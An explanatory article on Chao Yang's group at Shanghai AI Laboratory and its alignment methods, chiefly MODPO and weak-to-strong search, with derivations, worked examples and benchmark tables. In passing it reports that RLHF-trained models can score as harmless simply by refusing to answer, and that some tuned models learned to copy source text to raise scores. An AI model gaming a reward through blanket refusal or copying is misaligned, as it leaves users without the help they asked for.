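# Chao Yang's group at Shanghai AI Laboratory: aligning language models with multiple objectives and with small guide models

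## The group, and the idea that a language model contains a reward function

Chao Yang's group at Shanghai AI Laboratory works on the safety of large language models, programs that answer a prompt by producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Between 2023 and 2025, its members published a series of related papers on alignment, which means getting a model's answers to match what people want. Most of their methods rely on the same mathematical result. When developers tune a language model on human preferences, some texts become more probable and others less so. This change, measured on a logarithmic scale, gives each text a score. Under ideal conditions, the score ranks answers in the same order as the reward behind the preferences.

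The group used this score mainly in two methods. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) trains models for several weighted objectives, and weak-to-strong search uses two small models to choose among a large model's continuations.

### People and papers

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed institution whose primary aim is to support China's AI industry. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a report on Chinese bodies that do similar work to AI safety institutes, safety is not the lab's stated focus, though it has done a fair amount of safety work. Yang's group is not the only safety team there. Concordia AI, which reports on AI safety in China, names Shao Jing, a co-author of two of the papers below, as head of the lab's Large Model Safety Team.

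Yang joined the lab as a postdoctoral researcher in April 2022, while finishing a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua University. Yang's earlier publications, as listed in a CV, are mostly about robotics, including tactile sensors, grasping and imitation learning. Several concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The later move to alignment was probably a smaller change than it looks, since the alignment papers take many of their methods from reinforcement learning. Yang is now a research scientist and calls the group "Fundamental Large Model Safety & Decision Intelligence" on a personal homepage.

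Zhanhui Zhou was first author of several of the central papers. Zhou received a bachelor's degree from the University of Michigan in 2022 and began a PhD at Berkeley in 2025, according to Zhou's CV (Zhou, 2025). According to the author note in *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Zhou proposed the idea, wrote the code, designed the experiments, ran most of the initial ones and wrote the paper. Zhixuan Liu helped with many of the ablations (runs that vary one part of a method at a time), and everyone else, including Yang, gave feedback. Zhou and Jie Liu are joint first authors of the earlier MODPO paper, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), and Yang is one of its two corresponding authors. The name "Yang's group" therefore identifies who led the team but is less informative about who came up with each idea.

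The other papers in the series are a survey of conversation safety, a study of how safety training can backfire (*Emulated Disalignment*), a second method for steering a model while it generates (*Integrated Value Guidance*), and two papers from 2025, *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* and *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*. VLMs (vision-language models) take images as well as text.

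| Paper | Date | Venue | First author |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (MODPO) | October 2023 | ACL 2024 Findings | Zhanhui Zhou and Jie Liu (equal) |
| *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* | February 2024 | NAACL 2024 | Zhichen Dong and Zhanhui Zhou (equal) |
| *Emulated Disalignment* | February 2024 | ACL 2024, outstanding paper award | Zhanhui Zhou |
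| *Weak-to-Strong Search* | May 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Zhanhui Zhou |
| *Integrated Value Guidance* | September 2024 | EMNLP 2024 | Zhixuan Liu |
| *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* | 2025 | ICML 2025 | Zhichen Dong and Zhanhui Zhou (equal) |
| *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* | 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | Zhanhui Zhou |

The group does not seem to have written down its agenda, though Yang's homepage lists research interests and keywords. The closest thing to an agenda is *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper from the lab's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. In it, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that AI capability and AI safety should improve at the same rate, which would be a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. They sort existing techniques into three layers and cite MODPO, weak-to-strong search and integrated value guidance in the middle one, the "Intervenable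 Layer", which covers ways for people or other models to correct a model's behavior. But the paper is about trustworthy AI in general, and it only cites the three methods, which already existed when it was written. The common thread between the methods is inferred from the mathematics that their papers share.

### From preferences to rewards

Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But a label only ranks the two answers, and optimization requires a numerical score to maximize.

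The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a statistical treatment of paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two answers, and r(x,y) for a hidden reward that expresses how good an answer is. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

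where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. So the model leaves room for labelers who sometimes pick the worse answer. It also depends on nothing except the gap: adding 10 to the reward of both answers leaves every prediction as it was. And it has one reward function for everybody, so with labelers who want different things it can describe only some average of them, which is the difficulty that led to MODPO.

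Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by choosing the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. Then they train the language model to score well on it. Without some restraint this second step goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for texts like those it learned from, and because a model that chases the highest score can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

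maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π(y|x) is the probability it gives answer y after prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the same model before preference training. The average E is over the prompts and the answers π produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those answers, and it measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. RLHF usually optimizes this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which has to sample new answers from the model throughout training. This takes a lot of compute and often makes training unstable.

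### The closed-form solution

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref. The expression becomes the log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). That denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers do not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one:

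π\*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The remaining quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The log Z(x) term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so the best possible model is π\*.

The optimal model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The smaller β is, the faster the factor grows. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of the first answer over the second by about 1.1 at β = 1 and by about 2.7 at β = 0.1.

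As a recipe for generating text the formula is not much use, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. Even estimating it is expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The log-ratio in the first term is the implicit reward. It is the log-probability of a text under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned model. Rafailov and colleagues include the factor β in their definition. Leaving it out changes the scale of the scores but not which answer scores highest.

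Yang's group took all of this mathematics from earlier work. For the closed form, Rafailov and colleagues cite work going back to a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal. In the weak-to-strong search paper, Zhou and colleagues call the solution "well-known" and cite 2008 work on inverse reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues added a way to train language models using the closed form, and Yang's group built on their version.

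### Why Z(x) cancels, and how DPO follows

Suppose that y₁ and y₂ answer the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log[π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the two answers' rewards. The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Fitting the model to preference data therefore doesn't require Z(x), which nobody can compute.

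Z cancels only between answers to the same prompt, because its value depends on the prompt. The implicit reward can therefore rank answers to one question, but it cannot be used to compare answers to different questions. This limit does not affect tuning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model.

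Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the difference above into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training, π_θ, in place of π\*. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

averaged over the data. This is an ordinary classification loss, in which the task is to say which of two answers the labeler chose. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the model along the way. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round. That weighting matters in practice: when Rafailov and colleagues took it out, the model could degenerate.

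A small example shows the scale of the numbers. Let β = 0.1, and suppose that tuning doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B. The implied reward gap is

0.1 × ln 2 − 0.1 × ln ½ = 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14,

and the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A is σ(0.14), or about 53%. How probable A was to begin with makes no difference. For a gap of 1, and so a 73% preference, tuning would have to shift the odds between A and B by a factor of e¹⁰, roughly 22,000. That sounds enormous, but the probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens. If the shift falls entirely on A and A is 200 tokens long, it comes to about 5% per token.

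Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO-trained model to beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B, the model from which their DPO training had started. As a stand-in for PPO, they used a method that samples 128 answers and picks the one a learned reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well with far less computation per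 answer. The method spread quickly, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it through the same derivation.

### What the identity assumes

The identity is exact for π\*, the model that maximizes the penalized reward, but real training only approximates that model. Preference data are finite and noisy, training stops after a finite number of steps, and the network may be unable to represent the optimum. The log-ratio between a real tuned model and its untuned version is therefore an estimate of the reward behind the labels, and its quality depends on how well the tuning went.

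In a sense, every such pair of models contains a reward function exactly. For any tuned model π, the reward can be defined as β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Then Z(x) is the sum of π(y|x) over all answers, which is 1, and the closed form gives back π, so the model is perfectly optimal for that reward. This holds by construction, even for a badly tuned model. Whether the reward resembles what people want has to be tested, and the answer can differ from one kind of text to another, since the training pairs cover only a small part of what a model might write. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO models generalize to unfamiliar inputs compared with models trained on an explicit reward. In their one test, models tuned on Reddit summaries had to summarize news articles, and DPO did better than PPO.

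In the weak-to-strong search paper, Zhou and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising, on large instruction-tuned models without outside guidance. If the models' probabilities closely tracked human preferences, this search should have produced better answers, but they found no obvious improvement over ordinary generation. They say this is probably because the reward functions latent in these models do not match well with human preferences as approximated by the judge, GPT-4 Turbo.

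## Training one model for several objectives: MODPO

People who use the same language model often want different things from it. A hospital pharmacist who asks about lethal drug doses needs a full answer, while the operator of a homework site might prefer a refusal. Researchers therefore collect separate labels for separate aims, for example one for which of two answers is more helpful and another for which is less harmful. Each aim i has its own reward rᵢ(x,y), and a user's priorities become weights that add up to 1:

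w₁r₁(x,y) + w₂r₂(x,y) + … + wₙrₙ(x,y).

Each set of weights has its own best model. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Varying the weights gives a series of models along the front, and users can pick the one that suits them.

The standard way to train such a series is multi-objective RLHF. Developers fit a reward model for each objective, add up the rewards with the chosen weights, and run reinforcement learning on the total. Every new set of weights requires another full run, with the heavy compute requirements and instability of ordinary RLHF, and conflicts between the objectives make both worse. In the MODPO paper, Zhou and colleagues keep the weighted sum but drop reinforcement learning.

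### Deriving the loss

For a given set of weights, let π\* be the model that maximizes the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. The closed-form solution holds for any reward, including a weighted sum, so

Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Now choose one objective, k, that has preference data. Moving the other objectives to the right-hand side and dividing by w_k gives

r_k(x,y) = (β/w_k) log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − (1/w_k) Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j(x,y) + (β/w_k) log Z(x).

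The labels for objective k follow the Bradley-Terry model with r_k as the reward, and the Z(x) term cancels as it does in DPO. With the model in training, π_θ, in place of π\*, the loss is

−log σ( (β/w_k) { log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] } − m ),

where y_w and y_l are the answers that labelers preferred and rejected on objective k, and m is a margin for the other objectives:

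m = (1/w_k) Σ_{j≠k} w_j [r_j(x,y_w) − r_j(x,y_l)].

This is the DPO loss with β replaced by β/w_k and the margin subtracted from the log-ratio term. At w_k = 1 the margin vanishes and the loss is ordinary DPO. The loss is undefined at w_k = 0, so the model for that end of the front has to be obtained another way.

### A worked example

Let β = 0.1, give helpfulness and harmlessness a weight of 0.5 each, and train on the helpfulness labels. Answer A leads answer B by 1 on helpfulness and trails it by 2 on harmlessness. At the optimum, the gap between their log-ratios is

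(0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2)/0.1 = −5.

Training therefore cuts the odds of A over B by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The model learns to prefer the less helpful answer, even though it trains on helpfulness labels.

The margin makes this possible. Here it is (0.5/0.5) × (−2) = −2, and subtracting it adds 2 to the number inside σ. Before training, the log-ratio gap is zero, so the initial prediction is that labelers choose A σ(2) = 88% of the time. With a helpfulness gap of 1, they actually choose A only σ(1) = 73% of the time. Training corrects the prediction by making A less probable until the log-ratio gap reaches −5, which brings the number inside σ to 0.2 × (−5) + 2 = 1.

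This works only on average. A single label in favor of A always pushes the model toward A, and the margin only weakens that push. The push toward B comes from the 27% of comparable cases in which labelers chose the less helpful answer. Because a real dataset usually has one label for each pair, the model has to generalize across many similar pairs.

A simpler method would add two DPO losses, one for each set of labels, using the same weights. In this example, the gap would be about −3 instead of −5, because that method averages the preference probabilities rather than the rewards.

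### The two training stages

In the first stage, developers train reward models for every objective except k, or download public ones. In the second, they minimize the MODPO loss on the labels for k, once for each set of weights. They run the first stage only once, so each further model takes about as much compute as a DPO run. In code, the loss is two lines longer than DPO's.

For their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness labels with DPO and used its implicit reward in the margin. The same model served as the end of the front where helpfulness has no weight. The method can also work without preference data if developers label pairs of answers at random and use those labels as objective k. Random labels favor neither answer, so only the margin guides the training.

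### Experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks, with models of 7 billion parameters. For safety, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. It has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. For question answering, they used QA-Feedback, where the model answers from a supplied text. Annotators had compared answers for overall quality and marked irrelevant, incorrect and missing information. The team combined overall preference with relevance, factuality and completeness, one at a time.

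The main baseline on both tasks was multi-objective RLHF. Another was best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest weighted reward. The safety task also included "DPO soups", which trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters, and "DPO loss weighting", which adds up the DPO losses as described above.

The most controlled test used synthetic feedback. Two public reward models relabeled the 10,000 safety examples and later scored the trained models, so the scores measured the same rewards that produced the labels. Across six weightings, MODPO's front was at least as good as RLHF's and consistently better than those of DPO soups and loss weighting. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RLHF had this advantage because a model can be harmless simply by refusing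 to answer, a strategy that is easy to find with reinforcement learning. MODPO's lead was clearer at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.5 its models had also moved somewhat further from the reference model.

With the real human labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because GPT-4's content policy prevented it from judging helpfulness. MODPO again had the better front. In question answering, MODPO beat RLHF in all three combinations, but this evidence is weaker because the same reward models were used for training and for scoring the answers. Some models with a high weight on factuality or completeness had also learned to copy passages from the source text.

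The saving in compute was large. The figures below are GPU hours for training one model.

| Task | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

At these rates, six safety models would take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with RLHF, leaving aside the reward models.

### Is it equivalent to multi-objective RLHF?

Zhou and colleagues call MODPO theoretically equivalent to multi-objective RLHF. They prove that any reward function can be written as a scaled log-ratio minus a margin, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The loss therefore has its minimum at π\*, the same optimum as in RLHF. The choice of k should also make no difference. When they swapped the two safety datasets, or used an ordinary reward model for the margin, no version clearly beat the others.

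The proof assumes that the true rewards for the other objectives are known, but in practice developers only have estimates. If the margin overstates the difference in harmlessness between two answers by 0.2, at equal weights and β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap is off by 1, which changes the odds of one answer over the other by a factor of 2.7. RLHF with the same reward model would have the same error at its optimum, so both methods can miss what people want, and the error is no reason to prefer RLHF.

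The two methods have the same target but learn from different answers. During training, RLHF keeps sampling new answers from the model and scoring them, while MODPO uses only the answers in its dataset. If none of those is both helpful and harmless, MODPO's loss doesn't directly favor such an answer. Real training also stops before the optimum. The two methods can therefore produce different results, and their safety fronts did differ.

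### What the paper leaves open

Zhou and colleagues list several limitations. All their scores come from automatic evaluators. The largest test had only three objectives, all in question answering, though MODPO beat RLHF there too. They did not try multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning.

They also make the substantive assumption that people's preferences add up linearly. Suppose that three models score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and harmlessness. For any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two has a weighted score of at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the third, even though neither of the others beats it on both objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) responds to this problem by changing the weights during training. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) maximizes one objective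 while setting minimum levels for the rest. On synthetic data with a known Pareto front, that method came close to the front, and the existing methods in the comparison did not.

It is less clear how much this matters for MODPO. A model that behaved like the first of the three half the time and like the second the other half would average (5, 5), which beats (4, 4). If every such mixture is available, the front of average rewards has no dents for a weighted sum to miss. But a real network may not be able to represent the mixture, and a user may prefer a reliable (4, 4) to an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10).

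### Length as a second objective

Some second objectives need no reward model. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that repeated rounds of DPO make answers longer as well as better. In each round after the first, the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a separate reward model picks the better one, and the language model trains on the result. The loss adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the usual DPO term, where |y_w| and |y_l| are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected answers.

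This is the MODPO margin with negative length as the other reward. The margin is then −(w_j/w_k)(|y_w| − |y_l|), and subtracting it gives the extra term, with α equal to w_j/w_k. They used α = 0.02, which puts a weight of about 2% on brevity, so an answer 50 tokens longer needs one more unit of reward to offset its length. The margin is exact because tokens can be counted directly. Liu and colleagues credit both MODPO and a length-specific loss that Ryan Park and co-workers developed at about the same time.

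They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers its answers to a baseline's, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions, the rate rose from 17.7% to 29.4%, 42.1% and 50.5% over three rounds. Without the length penalty, it reached 45.5%, and the answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. The penalty helped, but the phrase "GPT-4 level" in the paper's subtitle overstates the result. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the model scored 20.7%, slightly below plain DPO's 22.1%.

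### Later comparisons

By 2025 MODPO had become a common baseline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the original comparison in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* and found, as Zhou and colleagues had, that MODPO generally beat DPO soups and loss weighting. They also found that it lost to MOD, an inference-time method that mixes the next-token scores of separately tuned models.

Li and colleagues focused mainly on pairs where the objectives favor different answers, which make up 53.83% of the pairs in BeaverTails. They trained MODPO on subsets of equal size with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs, and the front got steadily worse as that share rose. The worked example suggests that conflict alone need not distort the loss. But in a conflicting pair neither answer is better on both objectives, so the model has no good example to learn from. Li and colleagues' remedy fits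 this explanation. Their model writes a third answer and trains on it if it scores higher than both originals on every objective. This beat MODPO on both datasets they tried. However, removing conflicts also narrowed the range of behavior that the weights could produce.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, attribute the problem to gradients that point in opposite directions, and they adjust each training step to compensate. Their method produced better Pareto fronts than DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another DPO-style method. They make the same criticism of MODPO but did not test its margin loss, which is a single preference loss rather than a sum of competing ones. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about MODPO.

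*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares MODPO directly with plain DPO by training Llama-3 for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness and averaging the three scores. With helpfulness data from UltraFeedback, MODPO scored 64.55, barely above DPO's 63.55. With HelpSteer2 the lead was larger, 67.49 to 63.78. The OrthAlign method, which restricts the updates for a new objective to directions that hardly affect the earlier ones, scored about 75 with both datasets. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports identical baseline figures for this test, but the two papers share an author, so these count as one measurement.

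Huang and colleagues also report a separate test of training for two objectives together. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to harmful requests, and the helpful win rate comes from AlpacaEval.

| Method | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.15 | 71.05 |
| DPO soups | 60.38 | 67.32 |
| MOD | 67.30 | 68.32 |
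| MODPO | 69.42 | 75.03 |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00 | 69.06 |
| MORA | 96.54 | 79.13 |

MO-ODPO puts the weights in the prompt, so one model can be used with all of them, and applies DPO to answers sampled during training. It scores much higher than MODPO on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness. The table gives only one result for each method, and other weights would shift both results, so it cannot show which method has the better front. MORA, Huang and colleagues' own method, beats MODPO on both measures. It rewrites safety prompts to include a second, complementary request, so a good answer must be both safe and useful, and then trains with DPO. Like Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that better data can matter more than a better way of combining objectives.

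MODPO still needs one training run for each set of weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) credits it with avoiding the instability and resource demands of reinforcement learning, but describes the need for separate models as a weakness of fixed weights in general. Its own method infers suitable weights from each prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt, as MO-ODPO does, and train with PPO, concentrating on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. Their single run on BeaverTails took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven runs of multi-objective RLHF, and its Pareto front matched or exceeded RLHF's.

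Lee and colleagues did not include MODPO in their comparison. Zhou and colleagues measured 4.0 GPU hours per model, so training eleven MODPO models would take about 44 GPU hours, though the two setups differ too much for an exact comparison. MODPO reduced the compute needed for each run by removing reinforcement learning, but for anyone who needs many weightings, a single run with reinforcement learning may now take less compute than a separate MODPO run for each.

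## Steering a large model with two small ones: weak-to-strong search

Weak-to-strong search is a form of inference-time alignment, which steers a model's output as it generates. Unlike MODPO, it doesn't change the model's weights. The large model generates several possible continuations of an answer, and the method uses two small models, one tuned on preferences and one not, to choose which to keep. Developers can tune one small model and then use the pair with many large ones, including models they can reach only through a company's interface.

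### From scoring answers to scoring fragments

An ordinary reward model scores finished answers, but a search has to decide which half-written answers are worth continuing. The implicit reward can supply those earlier scores. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, the log-ratio is a sum:

log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σₜ log[π\*(yₜ|x,y₍<t₎)/π_ref(yₜ|x,y₍<t₎)],

where yₜ is token number t and y₍<t₎ is everything before it. Each term measures how much tuning raised or lowered the probability of one token. Adding up the terms so far gives a score for a partial answer.

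A running total can be a poor guide to how things will end. A search needs a value function, an estimate of the reward the finished answer will receive. Zhou and colleagues, building on work that Rafailov and co-workers did at about the same time, show that the running total is a value function if the tuned model is optimal. The closed-form solution gives a short proof. Under π\*, the probability of a partial answer y′ is the total probability of all the finished answers that begin with it. Summing the closed form over those answers gives

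π\*(y′|x) = π_ref(y′|x) · Z(x,y′)/Z(x),

where Z(x,y′) is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the untuned model might finish y′. Taking logarithms,

β log[π\*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] = V\*(x,y′) − V\*(x), with V\*(x,y′) = β log Z(x,y′).

V\* is a kind of soft maximum that gives good endings more weight than bad ones. V\*(x) is the same for every partial answer to a prompt, so ranking partial answers by their running totals gives the same order as ranking them by value.

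The match is less exact in practice, partly because a real tuned model is not optimal. Also, V\* applies when the optimal tuned model writes the rest of the answer, but here the large model writes it.

### Chunk-level beam search

The search keeps W partial answers at a time and extends them in chunks of L tokens:

1. For each partial answer, the large model samples K continuations, which makes WK candidates.
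2. Each small model computes the log-probability of each candidate, counting from the start of the answer. The tuned model's figure minus the untuned model's is the score.
3. The W candidates with the highest scores survive.
4. The process repeats until all W answers are complete, and the one with the highest score is the output.

Suppose W and K are both 2 and the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. The two partial answers are "Act quickly." and "Red wine stains". The log-probabilities below are invented.

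| Candidate | Tuned | Untuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act quickly. Blot it with a clean cloth | −14.0 | −15.5 | 1.5 |
| Act quickly. Heat felts wool and fixes tannins | −31.0 | −35.0 | 4.0 |
| Red wine stains are very hard to remove | −12.0 | −11.0 | −1.0 |
| Red wine stains wool, so use cool water | −22.0 | −24.5 | 2.5 |

The sentence about tannins and the one about cool water survive. Both small models give the tannin sentence the lowest probability of the four. The tuned model gives the blotting sentence about 24 million (e¹⁷) times the probability of the tannin sentence. But tuning multiplied the probability of the tannin sentence by about 55 (e⁴) and that of the blotting sentence by only 4.5. A small model can help select a sentence it would almost never write once a larger model has written it, which is why the guide can be weaker than the model it guides.

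The search samples every candidate from the large model, so it is unlikely to produce text to which that model assigns low probability. Zhou and colleagues rely on this instead of an explicit KL penalty.

### Two neighboring methods

With W = 1, K = n and chunks of unlimited length, the algorithm becomes best-of-n, since it compares only complete answers. Shorter chunks let the search drop weak openings early and use its remaining samples to continue better ones.

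Emulated fine-tuning, also known as proxy tuning, uses the same small pair differently. It adds the pair's log-ratio for each possible next token to the large model's own log-probability:

log π_EFT(yₜ) = log π_base(yₜ) + (1/β) · [log π\*(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)] + constant,

where π_base is the large model and every probability depends on the text so far. If tuning doubled a word's probability in the small model, then at β = 1 the method doubles its weight in the large one. This requires access to the large model's token probabilities and a vocabulary that all three models share. Weak-to-strong search needs only text, which the small models can split into their own tokens.

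### Sentiment and summaries with GPT-2 guides

Zhou and colleagues first used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to guide models ranging from GPT-2-large, with 774 million, to Llama-3-8B. The tasks were to continue film reviews positively and to summarize Reddit posts. For each task, a "gold" reward model, used in place of human judgment, labeled the small model's training pairs and later scored the results on 1,000 test prompts. The search used W = K = 4 and chunks of five tokens, and best-of-n used 16 samples to match.

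On summarization, weak-to-strong search beat the other inference-time methods by a wide margin and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. Before steering, most of those models already summarized better than the tuned GPT-2. On sentiment, emulated fine-tuning did better than the search wherever the vocabularies matched. That result used the best of five values of β, 1/4, which quadruples the adjustment to each token, while the search settings stayed the same throughout. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing sentiment mostly means swapping single words, such as "hate" for "love", which suits a method that adjusts individual tokens.

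Their results with different settings were consistent with this. With 16 candidates per round, keeping one answer worked best for sentiment and keeping eight worked best for summarization. Short chunks helped on sentiment, but chunks of intermediate length worked best for summarization, probably because the first few words of a summary reveal little about the whole.

These conditions were favorable because the same gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. The experiments therefore measured how well the guide passed on a known reward.

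### Instruction following

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, with gpt-4-turbo as both opponent and judge. Zhou and colleagues did no tuning for this test and used two public pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu. The tuned models in these pairs had length-controlled win rates of only 13.2% and 9.5%, respectively. The table shows the win rates of the models that the pairs guided. Best-of-n uses the Zephyr pair's implicit reward and as many samples as the search has candidates per round.

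| Large model | Unguided (%) | Best-of-n, Zephyr (%) | Search, Zephyr (%) | Search, Tulu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 19.8 |

Weak guides improved stronger models, but with Zephyr as the guide, best-of-n alone produced more than half of the gain for Llama-3-70B and nearly all of it for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. On gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the search used chunks of 100 tokens because the interface had to reread the whole text for each new chunk. Such long chunks made the search much more like best-of-n. Zhou and colleagues write that their method significantly outperformed best-of-n on this model, but the half-point difference is well within the sampling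 error for 805 prompts. The overall pattern is more convincing, since search beat best-of-n for all five models with both guides, by an average of 1.7 points.

These results are from 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced all the ones in the table. The results do not show that guides of this size would improve a current model.

### Integrated Value Guidance

In a follow-up from the same group, *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) asked whether the implicit reward is the best available value function. The alternative was an explicit value function, a network trained to predict the finished answer's reward from a partial answer. Integrated Value Guidance uses the implicit reward to adjust each token, as in emulated fine-tuning, and the explicit value function to rank the chunks.

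They tested two sets of guides on AlpacaEval, with W = K = 2 and chunks of 30 tokens. The results for Llama-2-7b-chat were:

| Guidance | Tulu set (%) | Ultra set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.04 | 10.04 |
| Implicit reward adjusts tokens | 10.09 | 11.53 |
| Implicit reward ranks chunks | 11.96 | 12.36 |
| Trained value function ranks chunks | 13.76 | 13.31 |
| Integrated Value Guidance | 16.46 | 15.92 |

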